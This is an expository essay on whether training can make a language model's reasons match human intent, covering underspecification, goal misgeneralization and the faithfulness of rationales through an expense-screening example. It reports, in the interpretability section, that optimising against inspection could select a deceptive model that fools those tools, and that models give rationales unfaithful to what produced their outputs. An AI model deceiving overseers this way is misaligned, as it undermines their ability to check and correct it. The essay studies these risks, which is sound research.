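# Aligning a language model's reasons with human intent, and the limits of its common sense

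## Rationales, intent and common sense

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use it to answer questions and to write or judge documents. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems behave as people intend. In much of this work, researchers judge a model by its outputs, such as whether the answer is right or whether people like it. A smaller part of the work examines why the model gives that answer, because a model can reach the right answer for a reason that the people who trained it would reject. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of over 400 papers, lists this among the field's known difficulties. Such reasons are hard to spot because people cannot see the inner state of a neural network.

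Suppose an office wants a language-model assistant to screen expense claims. Each claim is a form with a purpose, an amount and a line that reads "Receipt attached: yes" or "Receipt attached: no". The finance staff reject claims that have no receipt, and the assistant learns from a batch of their past decisions. By coincidence, every rejected claim in the batch is also for more than £500, and every approved claim is for less.

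Two rules now fit the batch perfectly: reject whatever has no receipt, and reject whatever costs more than £500. The assistant could learn either and score full marks. The rules give different results only on claims of a kind the batch lacks, such as a £12 taxi ride with no receipt or a £900 flight with one. The staff would reject the taxi and pay for the flight, while an assistant that had learned the £500 rule would do the reverse. Researchers call such cases out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the cases in the training data.

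### Reasons from models and reasons from people

A machine rationale is the reason a model gives for an output, or the reason that tests show it used. The simplest form is a highlight, a selection of words from the input that support the output. If a model rejects a £640 hotel claim, the highlight might be "Receipt attached: no" or "£640". *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, describes what researchers want from a highlight. It should be compact, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone would support the same prediction. A highlight that includes all the supporting evidence is also comprehensive. One of the paper's examples is a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. Highlighting only the first phrase is sufficient but not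 comprehensive, because the second also shows the verdict. A highlight can only mark words in the input, so if the expense form had no line for receipts, there would be nothing to mark for a missing receipt.

A written explanation, such as "Rejected because the claimant attached no receipt," does not have that limit. It can also include facts that are not in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from a dataset on logical relations, in which one sentence is about a race dog running on a track and the other is about a race dog running around his yard. The pair is labeled "contradiction", and the written explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Neither sentence contains that fact, so a reader who saw only "track" and "yard" highlighted would have to supply it.

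The third form is the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers: "This is a hotel stay at £640. The receipt line reads 'no'. The office requires receipts. Reject." Older datasets contain similar chains of facts, which people wrote to explain answers. The WorldTree datasets, which cover elementary-school science questions, use 6.3 facts per question on average. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, whereas it may write an explanation only after the decision, but either can give a false account of how the model reached its answer.

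Jacovi and Goldberg, as cited by Wiegreffe and Marasović, argue that "rationale" implies human-like intent and that "highlight" is a safer name for selected words. Their concern is fair, because a highlight on "£640" may mean only that the number affected the output, without any deliberation. As defined here, "machine rationale" implies only that kind of influence.

A human rationale is the reason a person gives for the answer or behaviour they want. For example, a finance officer might circle the receipt line or write "no receipt" in the margin. Researchers have collected many human rationales to use as extra training material, as patterns for models that explain themselves, and as a standard for judging machine rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support an answer. Where annotators could be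 compared, their agreement ranged from about 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that people mostly agree about reasons, though the top figure rests on only 24 documents. A machine rationale is plausible if people find it convincing or if it closely matches theirs. It is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the output, which plausibility does not guarantee.

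### What the person wants

Human intent is what the person giving an instruction or feedback wants done, including what they leave unsaid. It is easy to confuse with several related concepts. The much-cited paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things that an AI system could align with.

| Target | The system does what... | In the expenses office |
|---|---|---|
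| Instructions | the person tells it to do | It rejects everything without a receipt, even a mileage claim, for which no receipt could exist |
| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | It lets the mileage claim through, because the officer never meant the rule to cover it |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | It copies past decisions, including a habit of waving the director's claims through |
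| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | It accepts a card statement, as the officer would on learning that the auditors allow it |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | It steers the officer away from a shortcut that could cost them their job |
| Values | it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or society | It repays a trainee who lost a receipt, if fairness requires that |

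The oldest of the six worries is that a system will follow an instruction without doing what the person intended. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Gabriel's modern example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. According to Gabriel, closing the gap between instruction and intention may require a full model of human language and interaction, including the culture, institutions and practices through which people understand what a phrase implies.

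The expenses assistant has a record of decisions, which is closest to revealed preferences. Gabriel takes up a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy: any observed behaviour would be the best choice under a large set of goals. Inferring the right goal is therefore very hard without assumptions about how people choose. The £500 coincidence is a small example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives other reasons to distrust the record. It describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, because they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adaptive (fitted to what a person has learned to settle for).

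Gabriel also considers intentions insufficient, because people can intend things that are irrational, ill-informed or wrong. He ends up favouring principles anchored in values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes using the criteria people choose by that are not merely a means to something else. Researchers can at least ask people about these criteria. For the study of reasons, intent has a practical advantage over both Gabriel's values and these criteria. The finance officer can say what they meant and why without anyone first settling what fairness to trainees requires. However, an assistant could match a corrupt officer's reasons perfectly without being any more ethical.

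Intent alignment is a narrower notion still. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Because the AI only has to try, the definition allows for honest mistakes, such as rejecting a valid claim because the photograph of the receipt is too blurred to read. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, contrast it with behaviour alignment, which requires the system to act as the person wants. They say a system needs both competence and the right intent to achieve behaviour alignment, but that the right intent alone might prevent the most damaging failures, since any remaining failures would be mistakes.

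It is hard to say what "trying" means for a machine. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to define it mathematically, and that asking the system what it is trying to do would not be enough, because people would not know whether to trust the answer. A written rationale is such an answer, so the same doubt applies to it. It is also unclear how to describe the assistant that learned the £500 rule. The past decisions would be the same whether it is trying to do what the staff want and is wrong about what that is, or is doing something else that happened to match what they wanted.

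### How a model learns, and from what

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across web-scale text. Kenton and colleagues put the size of such a network at hundreds of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). The pretrained model can continue almost any document, including an expense form, but it is not yet an assistant. Next, developers fine-tune it on demonstration data, which are examples of the desired behaviour that the model learns to imitate. In the office, these would be old claims paired with the officer's decisions. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,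 or RLHF. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and scores the outputs. The stages after pretraining are called post-training, and efforts to improve models increasingly focus on them, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report.

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines feedback as information that a system receives to align it with human intent. The amount of information depends heavily on the kind of feedback. A label, such as "reject", is unambiguous and simple to interpret, but as Ji and colleagues note, it cannot fully convey the logic behind the choice. In the expenses batch, each label is a single bit, and both rules predict the same label for every claim. A thousand more claims on which the rules agree would not eliminate either rule.

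A comparison records which of two outputs a person prefers. Comparisons are attractive because people can make them quickly even when they would struggle to give a precise score, but they don't record how much better the preferred output is, or why. In an example from Casper and colleagues, repeated by Ji and colleagues, action A is always worth 1, while action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons and so looks better. Similarly, if someone prefers "Please send a receipt for the £640 hotel stay" to "Claim rejected", the comparison doesn't show whether the reason was its politeness, its length, or its mention of the receipt or the sum. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe that people often treat RLHF as another name for learning from such pairs,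 and they call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback.

A written explanation can convey much more. "The amount is fine, but there's no receipt" rules out the £500 rule in one line. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives a classroom example. When a pupil writes 18 + 17 = 25, the teacher can mark it wrong, supply 35, or say that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Only the last response tells the pupil which step to change in the next sum. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written comments between reward or preference labels, which provide one bit per attempt, and demonstrations, which can convey a whole solution but are costly to collect. A comment can locate an error, name the constraint that the output broke or suggest a repair.

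There is some evidence that models can use the extra information. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), models learned to write better summaries from comments and comparisons together than from either alone. But a model doesn't automatically absorb the comments. Song and colleagues found that when they let a model revise its work after criticism and rewarded the result, its second attempts improved but its first attempts barely did. This is a problem because people mostly want a good first attempt, and in use there is no critic to prompt a second. Their remedy was to train the model to produce the corrected answer without seeing the criticism, or to predict the criticism.

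Training methods in general differ in the same way. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer or choice, so the assistant gets full reward on the batch whichever expenses rule it follows. Rationale supervision also rewards agreement with human rationales, so the assistant gets more reward for rejecting the hotel claim because of the receipt than because of the sum.

### What nobody writes down

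Even a good comment leaves out most of the relevant knowledge. The officer who writes "No receipt" doesn't add that a photograph of a blank page is not a receipt, or that a receipt for somebody else's dinner doesn't count, because any colleague would know that. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge and expectations that speakers assume without stating. The remark about race tracks and yards is an unusual case in which an annotator had to state some of it.

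A language model gets its common sense mainly from pretraining. The pretraining prior is the full set of expectations the model has after that stage, before any feedback. It includes common sense as well as any errors and prejudices in the training text. Where the model already has the relevant knowledge, a short comment may be enough to make the model use it. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new.

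Writing about expenses is full of both receipts and spending limits, so the prior may not favour receipts. A round figure like £500 is the sort of limit above which a company might require a manager's signature. If the smallest rejected claim had been £487.20, the sum would look more like a coincidence. The rule the assistant learns may therefore depend on its expectations about offices as well as on what the finance staff did.

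Can training make a model's reasons match what people want, and how much of any match depends on what the model already assumes?

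## Why matching reasons is an alignment problem

Training on a model's reasons would be unnecessary if feedback on its behaviour were enough. The argument that it isn't enough, and that reasons bring a difficulty of their own, has five steps:

1. The same behaviour fits many reasons.
2. The reason a model acts on decides what it does in new cases.
3. So feedback on behaviour alone does not fix the intended behaviour.
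4. Human rationales carry some of the missing information.
5. Training can reach a model's reasons only through a measure of them, and a model can satisfy that measure without having the right reasons.

If these steps hold, matching reasons repeats the alignment problem at a second level. People want a model to act on good reasons, but they can only train it on a score for its reasons, just as they could only train it on a score for its decisions. Here, "the reason a model acts on" means whatever in the input determines its output.

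### Four rules for forty claims

Suppose the office's batch contains 40 past claims, and the claims with missing receipts are still exactly the ones over £500. The rules "no receipt" and "over £500" both fit the batch, and so do "no receipt and over £500" and "no receipt or over £500".

| The assistant rejects a claim if... | 40 past claims | £600 with a receipt | £12 without a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
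| it has no receipt | All correct | Approves | Rejects |
| it is over £500 | All correct | Rejects | Approves |
| it has no receipt and is over £500 | All correct | Approves | Approves |
| it has no receipt or is over £500 | All correct | Rejects | Rejects |

The staff want the rule in the top row. The other rules also fit because the batch contains no expensive claims with receipts and no cheap claims without them, so a rule could approve or reject claims of either kind. If every rejected claim, and no approved one, had also arrived on a Friday, the batch would lack six of the eight possible combinations of receipt, amount and day, and 64 rules would fit, most of them absurd.

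More claims of the same kind wouldn't help. To update the odds between two rules after seeing data, we multiply the earlier odds by the ratio of how probable each rule makes the data. "No receipt" and "over £500" both make the 40 decisions certain, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same would be true with 40,000 claims. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, but something other than the data must still determine which rule it learns, such as its pretraining prior or chance events during training.

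The choice of rule first matters when someone files the £600 claim. An assistant with the £500 rule would read the form correctly and still reject the claim, so the cause of the mistake would be its reason, not a lack of skill.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as common in machine learning. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data that developers keep back for testing. If the office kept back ten of its 40 claims, an assistant using the £500 rule would get all ten right.

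D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the training data favour the wrong reason. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors judged cancerous. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its score, because the ink indicated the doctors' judgement. In the expenses batch, by contrast, the receipt rule and the £500 rule both score 40 out of 40, so the data favour neither. Similar ties occurred in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Even changing the random seed, a number that sets the chance events in a training run, could produce models that performed equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

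### Correct feedback, wrong goal

In some of these failures, the system competently performs the wrong task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by behaviour. In a new setting, the system still has the abilities it would need for the intended task, but its behaviour fits a different one. It needn't contain an explicit goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, collecting the coin is closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end of the level.

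Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in the language model Gopher, without training it further. They gave it ten examples in which a computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but every example had included at least one question.

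Adding the missing cases can fix this. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained only on short games, where monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on longer games did not have this problem. The office could likewise add some £600 claims with receipts and some cheap claims without receipts.

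However, someone has to think of the missing cases first. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, even if it knew that she would prefer a video call. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. Feedback on behaviour can narrow down the possible reasons, sometimes by a lot, but it can't settle cases that nobody foresaw. It is less clear how often this causes trouble, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

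It can also be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether the feedback was incomplete or wrong. InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative and carried this over to a harmful one. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like that.

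In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a problem much like the expenses batch. They showed each model up to 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for example, an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that acts justly and writes informally. They then swapped the styles and asked the model to predict whether the same user would choose an informal system that avoids harm or a formal one that acts justly. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

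The number of examples barely changed the rate, which was 0.31 with a handful and 0.30 with either 20 or 40, much as the odds calculation would suggest. The models also clearly favoured the surface feature, though the examples gave them no reason to. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the rate only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning.

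These figures have limits. The examples were in the prompt and did not change the models' parameters, the perfect match between value and style was artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that the value is not always the reasonable guess, since a person might care more about formality. The 0.30 figure is therefore a weak measure of error. It is better evidence that the choices didn't determine the reason and that something already in the models did.

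### What a score for reasons can miss

A human rationale can supply information that the decisions lack. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, using agents that had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

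Agents that received only rewards tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. Other agents also had to predict a short explanation that consistently referred to one feature, such as shape. In the test, they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the other two. The agents were not language models. A program also wrote the explanations, so they were more consistent than a busy finance officer's comments would be.

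The office could try something similar by rewarding the assistant for highlighting the line "Receipt attached: no" whenever it rejects a claim. An assistant that decides by the receipt would earn the full reward, but so would one that decides by the sum and has separately learned to highlight the receipt line on every rejection. The two would make the same decisions and highlight the same lines on all 40 claims. Given a £600 claim with a receipt, the assistant that decides by the sum would reject it and might then highlight "Receipt attached: yes".

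Matching a model's reasons to human intent is difficult because training requires a numerical score. Developers have to turn "has the right reason" into a score using only what they can measure, such as a highlight, a written explanation or the activity inside the network. Kenton and colleagues warn more generally that developers who define an objective and then optimise for it will probably get the definition somewhat wrong, and that the system will do whatever that definition rewards.

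Both kinds of failure from the previous level can recur here. A score that rewards convincing explanations gives the wrong feedback if the most convincing one is false. A score that rewards highlighting the receipt gives correct feedback, but it is also consistent with an assistant that relies on the sum. Reward models that rate the better answer higher for a bad reason have the same weakness, and training a model on the principles in its model spec does not by itself remove it.

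Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might help. Shah and colleagues suggest using it to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. But any inspection that guides training becomes another score to optimize, and they add that this approach could end up selecting a deceptive model that can fool the interpretability tools as well.

A score for reasons may still be useful. The agents studied by Lampinen and colleagues produced their explanations and actions through separate outputs, so they could have predicted "shape" while choosing by colour, but they mostly didn't. Learning one rule for both jobs may be easier than learning two. If so, the score would rule out many wrong reasons, though not all. The fifth step is only that a gap between the score and the reason is possible. Experiments would have to measure how large it is in practice.

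### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for such differences in moral judgements. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, a dataset of short moral scenarios, with 100 from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, deontology (here, whether an excuse cancels a duty), justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each item and gave their reasons. Seven models did the same, three of them frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four of them open models (two from the Gemma family and two Slovene-centred models based on Gemma).

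The frontier models matched the majority human verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and the open models on 78.5% to 85.9%. People's own verdicts agreed 88.1% of the time, so on verdicts alone the frontier models look about as well aligned as one could ask.

For three of the five parts, people and models chose their reasons from fixed lists, so their choices could be compared. In commonsense morality, they could select any of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is one third. Where only one option was allowed, they used the rate of agreement.

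| Grounds | Among people | Among frontier models | Among open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Why the excuse fails or succeeds (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

On commonsense principles, the overlap between people and models is 0.350, compared with 0.420 between people. By this measure, a model's reasons are not much further from a person's than another person's are. The figure for people and models pools frontier and open models, so it doesn't show how close the frontier models came. Frontier models overlap with one another far more than people do, at 0.687. They may share a narrower view of what matters morally, or they may just fill in the form more uniformly.

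The grounds each group preferred are the better evidence of a difference. When judging excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time. Frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time and open models 55.8%. In one item, someone asks whether the other person is supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth, and the reply is "No because I stole this car." All three people and all seven models rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

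This could matter if the item changed slightly. Suppose the reply were "No, because my sister lent me this car." The excuse is still irrelevant, but nobody has done anything wrong, so a model that had rejected the original because of the theft would no longer have a reason to reject it. Machidon and colleagues did not test such changes. Their results support the claim that the same verdict can go with different grounds, but not that those grounds lead to different verdicts in new cases. The researchers also say that the models' stated grounds are not evidence of what caused the verdicts.

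Claude and Gemini agreed with people's verdicts almost equally often, but the grounds Gemini chose were considerably further from those people chose. A developer who compared the two models on verdicts alone would miss this difference.

If people who agree that an act is wrong often give different principles, as in the human figures, there may be no single human reason for a model to match. Some of this variation is harmless, because one act can be hurtful, dishonest and a broken promise, and two people who share a view may mention different parts of it. Some of it may be real disagreement. The five annotators also had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so a wider group might have disagreed more.

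How much this matters depends on whose intent the assistant is meant to match. If one finance officer gives the feedback, the assistant can aim at that officer's reasons. If three officers do, their reasons may differ. One may reject claims without receipts because the auditors require them, and another because a receipt is the only proof that the dinner took place. These two would agree on every claim until the auditors started accepting card statements. Training on the most common reason would hide this difference, and training on a mixture might produce a reason that none of the officers holds. Recording the disagreement and asking the officers what they want done when their reasons lead to different decisions would be more useful.

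### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Moral philosophers have long distinguished doing the right thing from doing it for the right reason. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing but deserves little credit for it. Arpaly calls the rightness of the act its moral desirability, and the credit the person deserves for it the act's moral worth. John Stuart Mill similarly wrote that motives make no difference to the morality of an act but a great difference to our opinion of the person.

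An office should care about its assistant's reasons even if the assistant pays the right claims, because those reasons affect which claims it will pay next. Kant makes a similar point in a preface that Lumen Learning reprints in a philosophy course. He writes that if an act merely conforms to the moral law and is not done for its sake, the conformity is "only very contingent and uncertain". For example, a grocer who cares only about profit will be honest only while honesty is profitable.

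Arpaly thinks moral worth requires more than reliability. Even if the profit motive always led to fair prices, she argues, the grocer's fairness would still be a kind of accident, because his reason has nothing to do with what makes the price fair. The case for matching a model's reasons doesn't depend on this view. If the office could test every kind of claim it would ever receive, it could ignore the assistant's reasons and check only its results. The objection is therefore strongest for narrow tasks in stable conditions, and much weaker for a general assistant that people will use in ways nobody has listed.

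Asking for reasons can also change which behaviour people think is right. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) found that her account of moral worth has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts this against utilitarianism. Similarly, a finance officer who tries to explain why the director's claims are always approved may decide that they shouldn't be.

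Another objection is that people often act well for mixed reasons, or for reasons they couldn't state, and we don't treat this as a serious problem. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. He resolves to turn Jim in and then finds that he can't. On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry acts for a good reason, which is that he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, but he never puts this into words and would explain his actions badly.

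The example shows that a model can have a good reason without being able to state it. It also distinguishes the reason someone acts on from the reason they give, and training needs to shape the reason acted on. Scoring stated reasons would give Huckleberry a low mark. It might give a high mark to another of Arpaly's characters, Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron refrains from killing Tamara, who is Jewish, because he sincerely wants to do what is right. If he said only "because it would be wrong", he would sound like anyone else, but his principle would not protect a victim who wasn't Jewish. Mixed reasons are tolerable in a model if the mixture gives the right result when its parts conflict, and an assistant that gives some weight to the sum may fail in those cases.

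Philosophers disagree about what the right reason is in such cases. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two camps. One holds that a morally worthy act is one that a person does because it is right. The other, which includes Arpaly, holds that the person must respond to the features that make the act right. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, defends the first view and requires that the person both care about doing what is right and know that the act is right.

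The expenses office offers a rough parallel. One assistant might reject a claim because it has no receipt, and another because it is trying to do what the staff want and knows that they want receipts. Both would handle the £600 claim correctly. If the staff began to accept card statements, the first would go on rejecting them, while the second could adapt once it learned of the change. But an assistant that is trying to do what the staff want also has to know what that is. If it believed that they objected to large sums, it would still reject the £600 claim.

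Matching our reasons could also do harm, because a model's may be better. The assistant might notice that several receipts are numbered consecutively and come from a restaurant that closed last year, while the officer rejected the same claims because the handwriting looked odd. Training the assistant to cite the handwriting would make it worse. Huckleberry's case is more serious, because a teacher who wanted his reasons to match those of the people around him would have taught him to turn Jim in.

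This is a good objection to copying whatever reasons people give, but a weaker one to aiming for reasons they would accept once they had the relevant facts. The officer would surely accept the point about the restaurant. Machidon and colleagues likewise want models to give grounds that people can recognise, inspect and contest, rather than reproduce every human rationale. Some human reasons are bad enough that even this would not correct them, as Huckleberry's neighbours show.

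When a model makes correct decisions for a reason that differs from the human rationale, people can't tell at first whether its reason is better or is a bad one that has not yet caused a mistake. To find out, they need a case where a better reason and a bad one would lead to different decisions, or they have to examine the reason itself. Examining the model's stated reason helps only if the model used that reason.

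## Three standards for a good rationale

People who want a model's rationale to match human intent may be asking for plausibility (it looks right to them), faithfulness (it describes what produced the output) or human utility (it helps them judge or act correctly). A rationale can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

Suppose a program sorts photographs of cats and dogs. All the cats in its training photographs were indoors and all the dogs were in parks, so it learned to tell them apart by the background. It correctly labels a new photograph "cat" and gives the reason "because it has whiskers". Most people would accept that reason. But the whiskers had no effect on the label, and the program will also label a dog on a sofa "cat". The reason also wouldn't help someone who had never seen either animal tell them apart, because dogs have whiskers too.

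| Reason given for "cat" | Looks right to people | Reports what the program used | Helps someone tell cats from dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has whiskers | Yes | No | No |
| It is on a sofa | No | Yes | No |
| Its pupils are vertical slits | Yes | No | Yes |

The sofa would still be a very useful reason for a developer deciding whether to release the program. Utility depends on who reads the rationale and what they have to do. In the expenses office, a new clerk could learn from a good explanation of why claims need receipts, even if the assistant had based its decision on the sum. But a manager deciding whether to let the assistant work unsupervised needs to know that it used the sum.

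Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure, since researchers can ask people to judge the rationale or can compare it with a human one. Faithfulness is harder because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, there is no true account of the model's reasoning to compare the rationale with. Researchers therefore test for something a faithful rationale should imply, such as a change in the answer when they remove the words the rationale cites.

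### Do explanations help people?

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured utility by having crowdworkers answer a question alone, then again after reading a rationale from one of three language models, the largest of which was GPT-3. Five people answered each question. The researchers called a rationale useful if the majority answer was wrong before reading it and right afterwards, not useful if the majority answer was wrong afterwards, and "unsure" if it was right both times.

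On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, 18% of the rationales were useful, 35% were not useful and 47% fell into the "unsure" category. On a second set of questions, 15% were useful and 55% were not useful. The "not useful" category includes both rationales that misled people and rationales that merely failed to help. Some "unsure" rationales may have helped by confirming a hesitant guess, so 18% is probably a low estimate of how often the rationales helped.

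Neither the model's accuracy nor its rationale's resemblance to a reference rationale could replace asking people as a measure of utility. On scales where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, utility had an association of 0.035 with whether the model answered the StrategyQA question correctly, and 0.041 with how closely its rationale resembled the reference. The figures for the second set were just as low. T5-Large, the most accurate model on StrategyQA, got 67% of the questions right, but 44% of its rationales were not useful. GPT-3 got 60% right, and only 26% of its rationales were not useful.

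The individual rationales are odd. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. A rationale placed the start of the movement in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth in 1888, yet it led people to the correct answer, yes. Another question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but the rationale described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with him, and people got the answer wrong.

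A better sign of utility was whether a rationale also helped people answer related questions, such as a rephrased version or one with the opposite answer. Joshi and colleagues automated this test by replacing the people with language models, which raised the association with utility to 0.227. When they used the automated score as a training reward, the share of T5-Large's rationales that were useful rose only from 15% to 17%.

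These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between accuracy and utility may last longer, because a model that is usually right can still argue persuasively for its wrong answers.

### Asking the model or tracing its answer

Researchers commonly get a highlight from a language model either by asking it which words mattered or by computing an attribution from the network, for instance by estimating how much a small change to each word would affect the output. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on three classification tasks where people had marked the important words.

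In one item, the first sentence describes five children playing soccer and the second claims that ten children are playing. People marked "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", while Llama 3 named "children" and "playing", where the sentences agree.

After the researchers fine-tuned three open models on the tasks, the best attribution method matched people's words more closely than asking the model did in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Asking GPT-4 Turbo gave the closest match on all three tasks, but the researchers did not compute attributions for that model, so the result doesn't show that attribution would match people better than asking would in the strongest models of the time.

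To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the highlighted words and counted how often the model's answer changed. The test didn't work at first because, on two of the tasks, Mistral and Llama 2 gave almost every input the same answer. Even masking the whole input changed under 2% of their answers. The researchers think this problem explains earlier results, such as the finding in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning made the test usable. The table gives the share of answers that masking then changed on the task with the soccer example.

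| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named when asked | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Random words | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Words from the best attribution method | 50.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Words people had marked | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

For Mistral and Llama 3, masking the words the model had named changed fewer answers than masking random words. Masking the words people had marked changed about half the answers for every model. So on this task, the models depended on the words people considered important but often failed to name them. Masking also makes a sentence unlike normal text, which alone may change some answers, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

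### Faithful highlights that mislead

In some systems, a selector picks words from the input, and a predictor answers using only those words. The selected words, called a highlight, are faithful by the usual definition because the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the highlight can still mislead.

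They imagine a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, and has also learned to pick the words people would pick. It can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then also classifies the review as negative. A reader would think the system had merely misread "disappointed", even though the answer would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

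The position of a highlight could also encode the answer, for example if the system highlighted words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decisions from the pattern of its highlights alone, without the words. For one system that judged film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accept that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the system's design prevented it from doing so.

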